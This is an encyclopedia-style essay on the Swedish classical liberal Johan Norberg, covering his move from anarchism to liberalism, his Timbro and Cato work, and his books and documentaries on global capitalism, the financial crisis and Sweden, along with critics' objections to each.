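# Johan Norberg: career, books and films of a Swedish classical liberal

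## From anarchism to classical liberalism: education, first books and Timbro

Johan Norberg (born in Stockholm in 1973) is a Swedish author and historian of ideas, best known for defending free trade and global capitalism. He has written or edited more than twenty books and presents documentaries on American public television. He is a senior fellow at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, D.C.

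Norberg defends classical liberalism, the view that society should be based on individual freedom, property rights, free trade and limited government. By contrast, the social liberalism that dominated Swedish liberal politics in the twentieth century accepted a large welfare state. Libertarians apply the classical principles more strictly and would limit the state to little beyond police, courts and defence, or abolish it. Swedes have often called both classical liberals and libertarians *nyliberaler* ("neoliberals"), a term rarely meant as praise. Norberg's main subject at university was the history of ideas, the study of how concepts and doctrines arise, spread and change, including how political parties came to be called "liberal".

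### Leaving anarchism

Norberg himself is the main source on his early politics. Norberg (2023) looks back over three decades in *Anarchy, Minimal State, and Job Utopia*, and an older biography on his website gives a shorter version. Both are recollections, written when he already knew how his politics had developed.

In 1988, aged fifteen, Norberg and his friends won a school election in the Stockholm suburb of Hässelby by promising to abolish the state and the ban on bicycles in the schoolyard. He had started from the premise that freedom is good and used it to judge compulsory schooling, taxes, drug laws, limits on immigration and finally government itself. He concluded that complete freedom must be best. The inference is weak because one person's complete freedom may interfere with another's. He ran into this problem with property, since he defended private ownership but could not say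 where or how accumulation should stop. He also disliked big business and modern technology and wanted to go back to nature.

On his website, Norberg wrote that he abandoned this position because he found collectivist themes in the main anarchist works and could not sympathise with the pre-industrial society they praised. The 2023 chapter separates the two reasons, describing him as still disliking industry after he had become disappointed with the anarchists.

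Norberg became an anarchist before he read any anarchist authors, and when he turned to them for allies, they disappointed him. Some wanted small communities in which the majority's opinion ruled, and others struck him as socialists under a new name. He liked Max Stirner, the nineteenth-century German philosopher of egoism, until he decided that Stirner cared more for his own freedom than for other people's. Abolishing the state does not by itself abolish coercion, because a village majority can coerce a dissenter as effectively as a government can.

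Whether the young Norberg had ever been an anarchist depends on whether anarchism is collectivist by definition. *The Routledge Handbook of Anarchy and Anarchist Thought* (Chartier and Van Schoelandt, 2022) includes rival definitions. Schmidt and van der Walt treat anarchism as a revolutionary and libertarian brand of socialism, and on their definition Norberg had never been an anarchist. David Morland defines it as opposition to the state, so on his definition Norberg was an anarchist, and the books that disappointed him represented only one branch of anarchism. On either definition, he had found a reason to avoid communal anarchism but not yet a reason to accept a state.

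Norberg came across the "neoliberals" through books that attacked them. He found Adam Smith and the Victorian free traders Richard Cobden and John Bright too moderate and too focused on economics. In 1990 his mother called him to the television, where Christian Gergils, a leader of the new libertarian network Frihetsfronten (the Freedom Front), was explaining that the only acceptable laws are those that protect life, liberty and property. Norberg joined the network, but it wanted a minimal state, and in his first article in its magazine, *Nyliberalen*, he asked readers whether they were content to reduce oppression "just a bit".

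By 1992 he had come to support a minimal state paid for by voluntary contributions. He does not say which argument persuaded him, but he was reading *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, in which the American philosopher Robert Nozick tries to show that a minimal state could grow out of anarchy without violating anyone's rights. Voluntary payment would have met his old objection to taxes, though it leaves open whether enough people would pay.

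Two other writers changed Norberg's view of industry. Friedrich Hayek, the Austrian economist, held that no planner can collect the knowledge scattered among millions of people, and that order can arise from their separate decisions without a designer. Norberg at first found this cautious case for liberty "decaffeinated" but warmed to it as he learned more economics. The novelist Ayn Rand bothered him more. She praised technology and industry as the most beautiful things people had made, while he thought of himself as a pessimist and a determinist. He was eventually persuaded by her notion of the "stolen concept", which means using an idea while denying what it rests on. Norberg came to think that he was condemning the industrial revolution while living a life it had made possible.

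This argument is not decisive, because a person can owe their life to an event and still judge it bad on balance. The stronger evidence is in the history Norberg was studying at the same time, which taught him that his ancestors had gone hungry. His *How Laissez-Faire Made Sweden Rich* describes the Sweden of less than 150 years earlier as poorer than Congo, with a life expectancy half as long and infant mortality three times as high as in the average developing country. In Ångermanland, in the north, his ancestors mixed bark into their bread when the crops failed. This history is a good answer to anyone who longs for pre-industrial life, but it does not by itself show that free markets in particular ended the hunger.

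### Frihetsfronten, *Nyliberalen* and the university

Norberg studied at Stockholm University from 1992 to 1999 and took a master's degree in the history of ideas. He also studied philosophy, literature and political science. By his own account he did the bare minimum and read the textbooks on the underground. Much of his education took place at Tritnaha, an illegal all-night club that the Front ran in protest against Stockholm's licensing laws. A banner over the counter said that guests had *fulla rättigheter*, which means both "full rights" and a full alcohol licence. Norberg tended the bar, and in the mornings he spent his earnings in the basement on books by authors such as the French free trader Frédéric Bastiat and the American anarchist Murray Rothbard.

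The Front's members also hid refugees from the Balkan wars and ran pirate radio. Norberg says the club had more than 10,000 members and that police raided it about eighteen times. He believes the city's politicians liberalised the licensing rules because they could not stop the activists otherwise, but his only evidence is the order of events.

Frihetsfronten also had critics on the Swedish right. A writer in the centre-right journal Svensk Tidskrift called it a leading part of a "crazy right" that was doing its own side a disservice. The writer objected mainly on tactical grounds, arguing that nearly sixty years of Social Democratic rule and thinking had left patient political work to do. There was also a difference of principle, because Carl Bildt's centre-right government of 1991 to 1994 wanted private firms to deliver welfare services within a publicly funded system, whereas many libertarians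 wanted to abolish that system.

Norberg edited *Nyliberalen* from 1993, when he was nineteen, until 1997. In 1994 the Front's press published his *Nyliberalismens idéer* (The Ideas of Neoliberalism). The network soon broke up in factional quarrels. He recalls that some members wanted to party and some wanted to fight the police, while he wanted to turn the Front into a "boring, intellectual think tank".

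Stockholm already had a free-market think tank, Timbro. In 1971 Sture Eskilsson, who worked in the information department of the Swedish Employers' Association, wrote a memorandum urging its directors to spend money on changing the country's ideas, particularly those of intellectuals, among whom he thought the left had the initiative. In 1978 he and the Association turned Timbro, until then a publishing company, into a think tank. A business foundation financed it at first, and the Swedish Free Enterprise Foundation has paid for it since 2003. In 2013 the Confederation of Swedish Enterprise, the successor to the Employers' Association, renewed its financial commitment. Timbro has also taken money from individual companies. Mattias Bengtsson, its chief executive from 2000 to 2004, has said that the drug company Pfizer gave about two million kronor for a programme promoting market reforms in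 health care.

Norberg was defending the minimal state by 1992, before he wrote anything for Timbro, which suggests that employers' money did not shape his beliefs. The money did give him a publisher and, later, a salary.

### Vilhelm Moberg as a liberal

Timbro approached Norberg after he wrote a newspaper essay on Vilhelm Moberg (1898–1973), whose four novels about Swedish emigrants to America are among the best-loved books in Sweden. This led to *Motståndsmannen Vilhelm Moberg* (Vilhelm Moberg, the Resistance Man, 1997). The book sold well and started a debate, understandably, since many Swedes took Moberg for a socialist because he wrote about poor peasants and wanted to abolish the monarchy. Politicians on the right also drew on his work. In *Mobergland*, a doctoral thesis on the emigrant novels, Liljestrand (2009) cites a parliamentary motion in which the conservative Lars Tobisson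 used a long quotation from *The Emigrants* to argue for private saving.

Norberg reads Moberg as a defender of the individual against the state. *Vilhelm Moberg's greatest drama* (Norberg, 2014), a lecture to the Vilhelm Moberg Society, begins with Moberg's famous temper. An electricity company once ran its wires over Moberg's land without asking. He fought until the company gave in, then told it to put the wires wherever it liked, because he cared about the right itself. Norberg finds the same principle in Moberg's definition of freedom as the right to act as one wishes as long as one respects the equal freedom of others. He also finds it in Moberg's attacks on wartime limits on the press, the state church, the broadcasting monopoly, and the secret registration of opinions, including communist ones. In a 1947 article, Moberg divided Swedes into the controlled, who produced the country's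 wealth, and the controllers, who lived off them.

On this reading, the emigrant novels are a national epic about a homeland people had to leave in order to be free. Liljestrand shows how the Cold War influenced the novels, whereas Norberg says that Moberg saw the Cold War through a much older Swedish quarrel between peasants and their masters. Norberg also concedes that he had mistakenly believed many of Moberg's theories about the judicial scandals of the 1950s, as later research by Dan Korn went against them.

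In Allmogens' *A writer and his view of history* (2010), a lecturer who has guided Moberg tours for 25 years accuses Norberg of trying to make the novelist a "bourgeois liberal". He accepts that Moberg was an anti-communist friend of America, especially in the 1940s and 1950s, but maintains that he also saw poverty as the product of class society and turned against the United States over Vietnam. The lecturer quotes a hunter in the last emigrant novel who tells the hero that his farm is stolen Indian land, and concludes that Moberg did not regard private property as natural or eternal.

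That conclusion does not follow. Calling land stolen implies that somebody had a prior claim to it, which a strict defender of property rights can accept. A character's speech also doesn't settle what a novelist believes, and this applies equally to Norberg, who quotes characters for his side. The lecturer's best evidence is a 1969 radio interview in which Moberg placed himself quite far to the left on most issues, among them the throne, the sword, the altar and the money bag. A classical liberal can share much of his hostility to throne and altar, but his hostility to the money bag is harder to reconcile with classical liberalism.

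Allmogens' *Vilhelm Moberg as politician and peasant anarchist* quotes a 1998 television documentary in which Eva Moberg, the novelist's daughter, said it was absurd to count him among the neoliberals. Social Democrats governed throughout his working life, she said, so they were the target of his attacks on power; under a centre-right government the same attacks would have looked socialist. Svante Nycander, a liberal newspaper editor, saw him instead as a constant opponent of state paternalism and every form of collectivism. Norberg gives this view some support by finding the stubborn individualist in novels from 1932 and 1933, when Social Democratic dominance had barely begun. Yet those characters resist the village and the party line, and a writer may sympathise with them without opposing a welfare state. Norberg seems right that Moberg distrusted authority, but it is much less certain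 that this distrust amounted to support for the free market. Eva Moberg's description of her father as more and more "almost anarchist" fits the evidence at least as well.

### A Swedish family tree

The debate over Moberg led to a commission for Norberg's second book, *Den svenska liberalismens historia* (The History of Swedish Liberalism, 1998). The book met a need in the libertarian movement he came from, whose ideas opponents could easily dismiss as foreign. Swedish libertarians had built their canon largely from translations. Between 1978 and 1986 Timbro's publishing house Ratio issued Hayek, Rand and Nozick in Swedish, and young activists interpreted their own welfare state through American and Austrian books.

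Norberg traced classical liberalism in Sweden back to earlier Swedish politicians. One was Johan August Gripenstedt, the finance minister of the mid-nineteenth century, who is said to have read Bastiat. Another was Anders Chydenius (1729–1803), a priest and member of parliament who developed early theories of economic freedom and whom Norberg credits with the world's first freedom of the press act, in 1766. If Norberg is right about this history, classical liberalism is an old Swedish tradition and the Social Democratic century was a departure from it.

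Norberg later argued in *Swedish Origins of ‘Liberal’ as a Political Label* that the political noun "liberal" was used in Sweden before it was used in the Spanish parliament of 1810 and after, where most histories place its origin. In March 1809 the Swedish army rebelled and King Gustav IV Adolf lost his throne. By early December the reformers in the new parliament were calling themselves "the liberal party", according to the transcript of a speech at their club. Looking for the source of the word, Norberg notes that Georg Adlersparre, the officer who began the revolt, had used "liberal" five times in a speech on free markets in 1804. A few years before that, Adlersparre's periodical had printed about a tenth of Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations*, the first Swedish translation of Smith. It included a passage in which Smith calls an economic doctrine "generous and liberal".

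The date of the speech is good evidence that Sweden came first. The evidence for a derivation from Smith is circumstantial, and Norberg notes that Adlersparre had already used the word in 1795, in a translation from Danish, though apparently in its older sense of broad-minded. If Norberg is right about Smith, the Swedish usage has Scottish origins, as he readily admits.

Continuity is harder to establish. The men of 1809 wanted a separation of powers, a free press, fewer inherited privileges and free enterprise, under a king. This does not show what they would have thought of a welfare state that voters had chosen, and Sweden's social liberals can claim the same ancestors. Norberg is also a participant, as well as a historian, when he writes about the libertarian circles of his own time. The book was still a success in Sweden. In The Daily Economy's *To Reach ‘Peak Human,’ Let Freedom Fuel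 Civilization*, a sympathetic reviewer recalls first admiring Norberg's "flowing and impassioned style" in a book on this subject.

### Posts before 2007

Norberg joined Timbro's permanent staff in 1999. He was assistant editor-in-chief of its web magazine, *Smedjan*, until 2002, and he set up a website to argue for free trade. His 1999 book, *Fullständiga rättigheter* (Complete Rights), defends the first 21 articles of the United Nations' declaration of human rights. This choice is a classical liberal one because those articles cover liberties such as speech, property and the vote, and stop just before the right to social security in article 22. In 2001 he published *In Defense of Global Capitalism*, which made him known abroad.

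From 2002 to 2005, he was Timbro's head of political ideas, although HumanProgress dates the start of that post to 2003. He was then a senior fellow at the Centre for the New Europe, a Brussels think tank, from 2006 until he moved to the Cato Institute in March 2007.

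## The case for global capitalism, from 2001 to "The Capitalist Manifesto"

In May 2001 Timbro published *Till världskapitalismens försvar*, which came out in English as *In Defense of Global Capitalism*. Globalization, the growing movement of goods, capital, people and ideas across borders, had by then become a main target of the radical left. In 1999 thousands of activists and trade unionists had protested in Seattle against a new round of World Trade Organization talks. Norberg (2003) recalls in *Globalisation and the poor* that about 1,500 groups, from churches to militant communists, had signed a statement beforehand accusing free trade of enriching a few and increasing poverty for most of the world's people. In the foreword to the Turkish edition, *Küresel Kapitalizmi Savunmak* (Norberg, 2019), he says the book came from his anger at such protests.

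Norberg, a former anarchist, was annoyed that some of the protesters called themselves anarchists. In the preface, which also opens the Spanish edition, *En defensa del Capitalismo Global* (Norberg, 2020), he complains that they wanted the state to regain control over people and companies that ignored borders. He says he still wants the freedom he wanted at school, but now under laws that stop one person's freedom from harming another's.

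Norberg uses "capitalism" to mean free competition, with secure property and the liberty to trade. He excludes companies that seek privileges from politicians, which he calls a threat to the free market. He describes global capitalism in this sense as more a future possibility than an existing system. This definition risks counting every success as capitalism and every failure as a lack of it, in which case no evidence could count against the system. Norberg avoids this problem only where he compares countries that opened their economies with countries that did not, so his case depends heavily on those comparisons.

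The book was a bestseller in Sweden and has appeared in more than 25 languages. In 2002 it won the Sir Antony Fisher Memorial Award from the Atlas Economic Research Foundation. In 2003 the German Hayek foundation gave Norberg its gold medal, which he shared with Margaret Thatcher and Otmar Issing, the chief economist of the European Central Bank. Both bodies promote free markets, so the prizes are better evidence of his standing among allies than of whether he was right.

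Other readers' opinions cut across left and right. Torbjörn Tännsjö, a socialist philosopher, found the book agreeable and recommended it to the labour movement's discussion circles. Norbert Blüm, a Christian Democrat and former West German labour minister, wrote that he had "seldom read so much drivel packed into one book". The IEA, a free-market think tank in London, quotes him in its *Book review* of Norberg's later *Capitalist Manifesto*. Blüm added that the market economy deserved better defenders and that Norberg had not outgrown his school party.

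Norberg also wrote two books with America Vera-Zavala, a left-wing writer and critic of globalization. *Global rättvisa är möjlig* (Global Justice Is Possible) was published in 2001, and the second book, about Sweden, in 2006. In 2003 he presented *Globalisation is Good*, a film for Britain's Channel 4 that draws on the 2001 book.

### Openness and growth

Norberg argues that countries that open to trade and investment grow faster, and that growth raises the incomes of the poor. He concludes that opening an economy reduces poverty.

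The argument is that a poor country can grow faster by importing capital and technology that richer countries have already paid to develop. It can specialise in what it makes best and buy the rest abroad, while foreign competition forces its companies to improve. Norberg gives Sweden as an early case. After a trade agreement with England and France in 1865, Swedes sold steel and timber and bought food. Their wages rose from 33 per cent of the American average in 1870 to 56 per cent in the early 1900s, even though American wages were rising fast. Emigration probably helped too, since more than a million Swedes left, which made labour scarcer. Norberg could count that as a benefit of open borders, but it is separate from the benefit he credits to trade in goods.

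Norberg writes that countries with open markets grow three to five times as fast as closed ones. In the best-known study of this kind, Sachs and Warner (1995) tried to explain why poor countries as a whole had not been catching up with rich ones, and concluded that only open economies tended to catch up. In their data, as reported by the Cato Institute, open developing countries grew by 4.5 per cent a year in the 1970s and 1980s and closed ones by 0.7 per cent. An economy doubles in about 16 years at the first rate and in about a century at the second. In *The Elixir of Growth*, Sachs puts the average growth advantage of open economies at 2.45 percentage points a year across 111 countries, rich and poor.

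Other economists have questioned how much of this gap is due to trade. Openness is hard to measure, and governments that keep out imports often have other bad policies, so it is difficult to tell which policy slowed growth. Oddly, an updated version of the data still classified China and India as essentially closed in 2000, although Norberg's book has a section on the progress of each.

Norberg can reply that what matters is the direction of change. He cites a World Bank report on 24 developing countries, home to three billion people, that were quickly integrating into the world economy. Their annual growth per person rose from 1 per cent in the 1960s to 5 per cent in the 1990s. This is good evidence that countries tend to grow faster as they open up, though growth also increases trade, so some of the causation may run the other way. It is weaker evidence for free trade, because a country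 can trade much more than before and still have high tariffs.

This distinction matters most in East Asia. Common Dreams (2019) published the objection that East Asian countries gained from globalization because they had protected their industries earlier and kept managing their trade. Joe Studwell makes a similar case in *How Asia Works*. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, he thinks poor countries should start with land reform and industrial support and free their markets gradually. Both respond to the general position rather than to Norberg himself.

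Norberg replies with the example of Taiwan, which was as poor as Kenya in 1950 and twenty times richer half a century later. He attributes the difference to Taiwan's decision to specialise and export, while African and Latin American countries tried to make everything at home. He illustrates the change with a Mr. Wang, whose parents were poor farmers until they received property rights to their land in the 1960s and could borrow and invest. Wang went on to manufacture Barbie dolls and skateboards, lost two fingers to a machine and became a millionaire.

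The story supports Studwell's argument almost as well as Norberg's, since it begins with land. Both writers agree that secure farms and exports helped Taiwan, but they disagree on whether state support for industry also helped or exporters succeeded despite it. Comparing Taiwan with Kenya cannot settle this, because the two differed in far more than trade policy. The comparison does count against protecting industries that never have to sell abroad, but that is a narrower conclusion than Norberg wants.

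He also blames rich countries for keeping poor countries' goods out. Western governments had freed most trade since 1945 but made exceptions for textiles and farming, where poor countries could compete. By his account, rich countries spent almost a billion dollars a day protecting agriculture, enough each year to fly all 60 million of their cows around the world in business class, with nearly $2,000 in pocket money per cow. Yet he thinks poor countries' own barriers do more harm. Developing countries charged each other tariffs more than two and a half times as high as those they faced from industrialised countries.

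Norberg also argued that domestic rules mattered. In Nairobi he met a woman who sold samosas without a licence and so had to bribe the police. Getting a licence took 11 procedures, 61 days and half a year's income. This part of his case does not depend on the dispute about East Asian tariffs, since few defenders of industrial policy would defend such rules.

### Growth and the poor

Norberg bases his claim that growth reaches the poor on the work of David Dollar and Aart Kraay, two World Bank economists who studied income statistics from 80 countries over 40 years. They found that when an economy grew by 1 per cent, the incomes of the poor also rose by 1 per cent on average. Norberg therefore rejects the phrase "trickle-down", which suggests that the poor must wait for what the rich leave. He argues that both gain at the same time, because the labour of the poor becomes more valuable and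 goods become cheaper relative to their wages.

If all incomes rise by 10 per cent, someone on $1 a day gains 10 cents and someone on $100 a day gains $10, so the gap between them widens in dollars. An average can also include countries where growth did not help the poor, and Norberg accepts that there are exceptions. The article in Common Dreams goes further and blames trade for increasing inequality within countries and driving some regions deeper into poverty.

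Norberg answers that inequality and poverty are different things. In China, incomes grew faster in the cities than in the countryside, so relative poverty rose while, as he puts it, everybody became richer. He calls himself an "absolutist" who asks how much people have, regardless of what their neighbours have. This is a reasonable reply to the claim that the poor are getting poorer. It does not answer people who object to inequality for its own sake, or who fear that the rich will use their money to gain political power. It also fails for any region that did become poorer, and an average from 80 countries does not change that.

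Norberg accepts much of the economist Amartya Sen's point that poverty includes powerlessness as well as low income, and he also uses measures other than income. Over half a century, life expectancy in developing countries rose from 46 to 64 years and infant mortality fell from 18 to 8 per cent. Chronic hunger and child labour halved in thirty years. Medicine and public health surely contributed to these gains. Norberg would say that growth paid for both, but the figures alone cannot separate their effects from those of growth.

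The argument was most heated over factories. In *Poor Man's Hero*, a 2003 interview with Reason, Norberg calls sweatshops a natural stage of development and says people should compare them with the other work available. In Vietnam he met Tsi-Chi, who earned five times as much making shoes for Nike as she had on the family farm. She wanted her son to become a doctor. If Western consumers boycotted the factory, she would have to go back to farming. Norberg's reasoning works well against a boycott but less well against a campaign for safer machines or shorter hours, which might improve the job without destroying it.

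Jerry Muller, a historian of capitalism, discussed this example with Norberg present at a forum the IMF (2003) held in Washington. Muller pointed out that former shoe workers in New Hampshire had lost both their jobs and their way of life. He said their stories would always move American voters more than stories from Vietnam. Muller supported trade and meant this as a warning about politics. Ann Florini of the Brookings Institution, another panelist, thought the losers should have a say in how society reduces the harm to them. Norberg complained that politicians present liberalisation as something outsiders force on them. He compared them to parents who threaten their children with a goblin if they refuse to eat their salad, and whose children grow up and start an anti-goblin movement.

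### Where to draw the poverty line

Most of Norberg's figures for extreme poverty come from the World Bank, which has revised its poverty line several times. His 2003 essay uses $1.08 a day, adjusted for local prices. By that standard, slightly more than 30 per cent of the world was extremely poor in 1980 and about 20 per cent around 2000. The number of poor people fell by some 200 million in those two decades, although the world's population grew by 1.8 billion.

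Norberg thought this estimate too pessimistic, because surveys miss part of people's income. He cited Surjit Bhalla, a former World Bank economist, who added data from national accounts and found a fall from 44 to 13 per cent. Norberg did not claim to know which estimate was right and said only that both showed a fall.

The World Bank later used a poverty line of $1.90 a day, which gives higher rates. Advisor Perspectives gives 52 per cent for 1981. Norberg (2018), in *Globalization's greatest triumph*, gives 36 per cent for 1990 and 10 per cent for 2015, and the same World Bank series has about 29 per cent for 1999. On the later line, then, the 2001 book understated both how many people were still poor and how much the poverty rate had fallen, since it had dropped by about 23 percentage points in two decades rather than about 10. Between 1990 and 2015 the number of extremely poor people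 fell by almost 1.2 billion, or roughly 130,000 a day.

In June 2025 the World Bank raised its extreme poverty line to $3 a day. By this measure, more than two-fifths of the world was extremely poor in 1990, more than a third around 2000 and about a tenth in 2025. Each rate is higher than under the $1.90 line, but the decline is at least as steep.

Critics such as the anthropologist Jason Hickel consider all these lines too low and would count about four billion people as poor today. They address the general claim that poverty is falling and do not name Norberg. A higher line greatly increases the number of people still counted as poor but has less effect on the direction of the trend, at least for lines near the bottom. In the NBER paper *The Disturbing "Rise" of Global Income Inequality*, the economist Xavier Sala-i-Martin used another method and found that the poverty rate fell over 25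 years from 20 to 5 per cent at $1 a day and from 44 to 18 per cent at $2 a day.

Norberg therefore has good evidence that the poor as a group have not become poorer, but no choice of poverty line can show why they became less poor. To explain that, he still needs the comparisons between open and closed economies, which are more disputable.

### Naomi Klein

The protest movement lost momentum after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when storming summits began to look sinister, as the London Review of Books noted. Naomi Klein, the Canadian who wrote *No Logo*, gave the movement a new argument in *The Shock Doctrine* (2007). She claimed that governments use wars, coups and disasters to push through market reforms that voters would otherwise reject, and she cast the economist Milton Friedman as the chief villain. Her examples included Chile under Pinochet, Britain under Thatcher, China after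 the Tiananmen Square massacre, and Iraq.

The philosopher John Gray had put forward an earlier version of this idea, describing the spread of free markets almost as a coup by ideologues. Norberg replied in 2001 that most of the reformers weren't liberals. He said they were Chinese and Soviet communists, Latin American protectionists and Asian nationalists who had seen their own controls fail.

In 2008 Norberg answered Klein at length in a Cato paper, *The Klein Doctrine*. He says that the Tiananmen massacre stalled China's market reforms for years, which would make it a poor example of a shock that helped them. He argues that Thatcher's economic policies had strong public support and did not need the Falklands War as cover. He also says that Friedman condemned Pinochet's regime and opposed the invasion of Iraq. Klein replied the same year, citing a 2003 interview in which Friedman had defended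 the Iraq war.

For the wider dispute, whether market reform needs force matters more than who is right about Friedman. Norberg cites surveys in which politically free countries tend to have freer economies, which is evidence against a general link between markets and repression. But Vietnam and China, two of his favourite success stories, liberalised their economies under communist dictatorships, so he cannot claim that political and economic freedom always arrive together. Even if Klein's thesis were true, it would not refute Norberg's premises, because reforms that people never voted for may still make them richer.

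### Making the case again in 2023

Norberg returned to the subject in *The Capitalist Manifesto* (2023). In a Warsaw lecture, *Why will the free market save the world?* (Norberg, 2025), he said the world needs such a manifesto at least once every twenty years. In his 2001 book he had mainly answered the left, but many conservatives had since turned against free trade too. By 2018, when he published *Globalisering i protektionismens tid*, a report for a Stockholm think tank, people were using "globalist" as an insult for supporters of liberal democracy and markets. In the preface to the manifesto, he asks what happened to Reagan and Thatcher. He answers the anti-capitalist left in some chapters and the nationalist right in others.

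Norberg's central claim is the same as in 2001, with newer numbers. In Warsaw he called the years since 2000 both awful and the best in human history. Child mortality had halved, and some forty countries had cut their carbon emissions while their economies grew. He was less careful in describing the pessimism he was arguing against. He said that 56 per cent of people worldwide think humanity is doomed, but the study he cites surveyed young people about climate anxiety.

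Much of the new material covers events after 2001, including the financial crisis, the pandemic, and the rise of China and the large technology companies. Norberg argues that China prospered when it freed its markets and has suffered when the party tightened control. He also responds to the case of Muller's shoemakers. Manufacturing jobs have been declining since the 1970s in the United States, Germany and Japan, and since 2013 even in China, while American industrial production has more than doubled since 1980. He concludes that rising productivity eliminated more of these jobs than trade did. That may well be true of whole countries, but it wouldn't comfort a town whose factory closed because of imports.

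During the pandemic many politicians decided that long supply chains were dangerous and that production should return to their own countries. Norberg replies that the companies with the most complex international supply chains recovered fastest, because they had more suppliers and more practice in switching between them. These companies may also have been larger and richer, which would have helped in any crisis. His advice to spread the risk is sensible, but it partly supports the worry about depending on a single country such as China.

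The chapter that attracted the most attention defends the richest 1 per cent. Norberg argues that anyone who grows rich in a free market must have given many people something they wanted, citing Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk among his examples. In October 2023 Musk told his more than 100 million followers on X that the book explained why capitalism is "not just successful, but morally right", and singled out that chapter. Newspapers as far away as India reported the post. The book has since appeared in about 30 languages.

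Musk had an obvious interest in the argument, which doesn't make it wrong. But the argument covers only fortunes made in a free market, and his company SpaceX earns a good deal of its money from government contracts. By the standard Norberg set in 2001, one would first have to ask whether a company won its contracts by competing or by seeking favours.

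## The Cato Institute, the documentaries and the 2018 video on artificial intelligence

Norberg became a senior fellow at the Cato Institute on 15 March 2007. According to his profile on the institute's website, he works on globalization, human progress and intellectual history. In this role, he argues for classical liberal ideas in books, essays, newspapers, broadcasts and films. He lives in Sweden and still writes for Swedish readers.

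Cato published Norberg's reply to Naomi Klein in 2008 and his book on the financial crisis in 2009. Since then he has written for its *Policy Report* and, in October 2026, for a project against government ownership of American companies. Commercial publishers have issued his better-known later books.

### "Financial Fiasco"

In *Financial Fiasco* (2009), Norberg put much of the blame for the 2008 crash on governments and central banks, whereas many people took the crash as proof that unregulated markets had failed. The subtitle refers to America's infatuation with home ownership and easy money.

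After technology shares crashed in 2000, the Federal Reserve cut interest rates and kept them low, which made borrowing cheap and pushed up house prices. Politicians wanted more Americans to own their homes, and Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-backed mortgage companies, helped by buying loans from banks. Banks also bundled mortgages into securities, and rating agencies gave many of these their top grade, AAA.

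In *My chat (+transcript) with Johan Norberg on the case for capitalism*, a podcast with the economics writer James Pethokoukis, Norberg explained why the losses spread so widely. He said regulators had tried to make capitalism very safe by steering everybody towards the same AAA-rated securities. Banks that all make the same bet fail together if it goes wrong, whereas some would survive if they had made different bets.

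A serious objection is that private companies made most of the worst decisions. Private lenders issued most of the riskiest mortgages, Wall Street banks packaged them, and the sellers paid the agencies that rated the packages. Spain and Ireland also had housing bubbles, without equivalents of Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac. Norberg could answer that the European Central Bank's interest rates were too low for both countries. That would support easy money as a cause, but it would also make American housing policy look less important. His point about uniform rules is stronger, because it applies in any country where regulators favour the same assets. It explains why banks wanted AAA securities, but not why the agencies gave that rating to bad ones.

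The Swedish edition has a more even-handed subtitle, which says that the state, capital and "you and I" sank the world economy.

### "Sweden: Lessons for America?"

The Free To Choose Network is named after Milton Friedman's 1980 television series, which it still distributes. Norberg made films for the network about India, energy and Adam Smith before he became executive editor of its production arm in January 2017. He both writes and presents the documentaries.

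*Sweden: Lessons for America?* (2018) replies to Americans who hold up Sweden as proof that socialism works. Norberg says Sweden is not socialist, because its government doesn't own the means of production. He concedes that heavy taxing and spending in the 1970s and 1980s produced something resembling socialism, and says the economy worsened during that period.

Norberg gives the history behind the film in his essay on laissez-faire. He writes that in 1950, when Sweden was already famous as a success, it had lower taxes and a smaller public sector than the United States or the rest of Europe. He told Pethokoukis that the state later doubled in size, that companies such as Ikea and Tetra Pak left, and that the private sector created no net jobs for thirty years. After a financial crisis in the early 1990s, Sweden freed its markets again.

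Norberg attributes the recovery to particular reforms. Parents can use school vouchers at private schools, and he told Reason (2019) that nearby public schools often improve "because they have to". Sweden also moved part of its pension system into private accounts. He says voters were frightened of this at first but accepted it when they realised that the whole system might otherwise collapse.

Norberg says that Sweden found its rich too few and too mobile to pay for a universal welfare state, so ordinary earners pay for most of it. He cites tax rates of up to 60 per cent for Swedes with below-average incomes and a value-added tax of 25 per cent. He told Pethokoukis that the poor are "loyal taxpayers" because they don't move abroad or hire tax attorneys.

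In Cato's *Policy Report*, Norberg (2020) writes that to turn America into Sweden, Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would have to introduce school vouchers and private pension accounts, close Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and abolish minimum wage laws and taxes on property, gifts and inheritance.

The list is accurate enough to rebut the claim that Sweden is socialist, but it leaves out some context. Sweden has no minimum wage law because unions and employers set wage floors in collective agreements, which cover nearly nine in ten employees. Repealing the minimum wage in an American state would not create such agreements. Sweden also replaced its national property tax on homes in 2008 with a capped municipal fee, which homeowners still pay.

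Norberg is inconsistent about when the large state began. He told Pethokoukis that Sweden had very limited government until the early 1970s, but he wrote in the essay that politicians began to tax and redistribute on a large scale around 1950. If the essay is right, the state was expanding through the 1950s and 1960s, when Sweden's economy grew fast. He could reply that the damage took time to appear, or that only the later expansion went too far. Either reply would complicate the lesson for America, because it would imply that a country could enlarge its welfare state considerably before growth suffered.

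*Retrenchment without liberalisation* (Bergh and Erlingsson, 2025) also complicates the story of recovery. It found that tax revenue and economic freedom both rose in Sweden during the 1980s and 1990s, which supports Norberg's view that free markets can pay for a large welfare state but counts against treating high taxes as the main obstacle to reform. It also found that taxes, the generosity of welfare and economic freedom all fell between 2000 and 2020, so Sweden was moving away from economic freedom for much of the period in which Norberg was recommending it as a model. Bergh and Erlingsson credit the earlier reforms to pragmatism, official inquiries that built consensus, and close contact between politicians and academics, which is a less libertarian lesson for America than Norberg's.

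A critic would point out that Swedish results in the international PISA tests fell sharply between 2000 and 2012, after the school voucher reform of 1992. Vouchers may not have caused the fall, and schools facing competition may still have done better than others. But the national results give little support to the claim that competition raised standards generally.

The film's definition of socialism causes a different problem. In October 2023 Norberg discussed his new book at the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2023), a Washington think tank that campaigns against regulation. He made fun of Western admirers of the Soviet Union, Cuba and Venezuela, who praise each experiment, then make excuses for it, and finally say it was never real socialism. A socialist could accuse him of the reverse, because he treats Sweden's good years as not socialist and its bad years as nearly socialist. He has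 a fair defence, since state ownership is a standard definition of socialism and he applies it to the bad years too. But under that definition, Sweden's troubles in the 1970s are evidence against high taxes and spending, not against socialism.

Norberg was once harsher about Sweden. Reason's *Sweden, Rotting From Within* describes an earlier article in which he criticised the country for keeping the world's highest taxes, generous social security and a heavily regulated labour market despite the reforms of the 1990s. Both accounts praise those reforms, but the article focuses on what Sweden had failed to change.

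### Subsidies and state ownership

*Corporate Welfare: Where's the Outrage?* (2021) covers government favours to companies, which Norberg had already complained about in his 2001 book.

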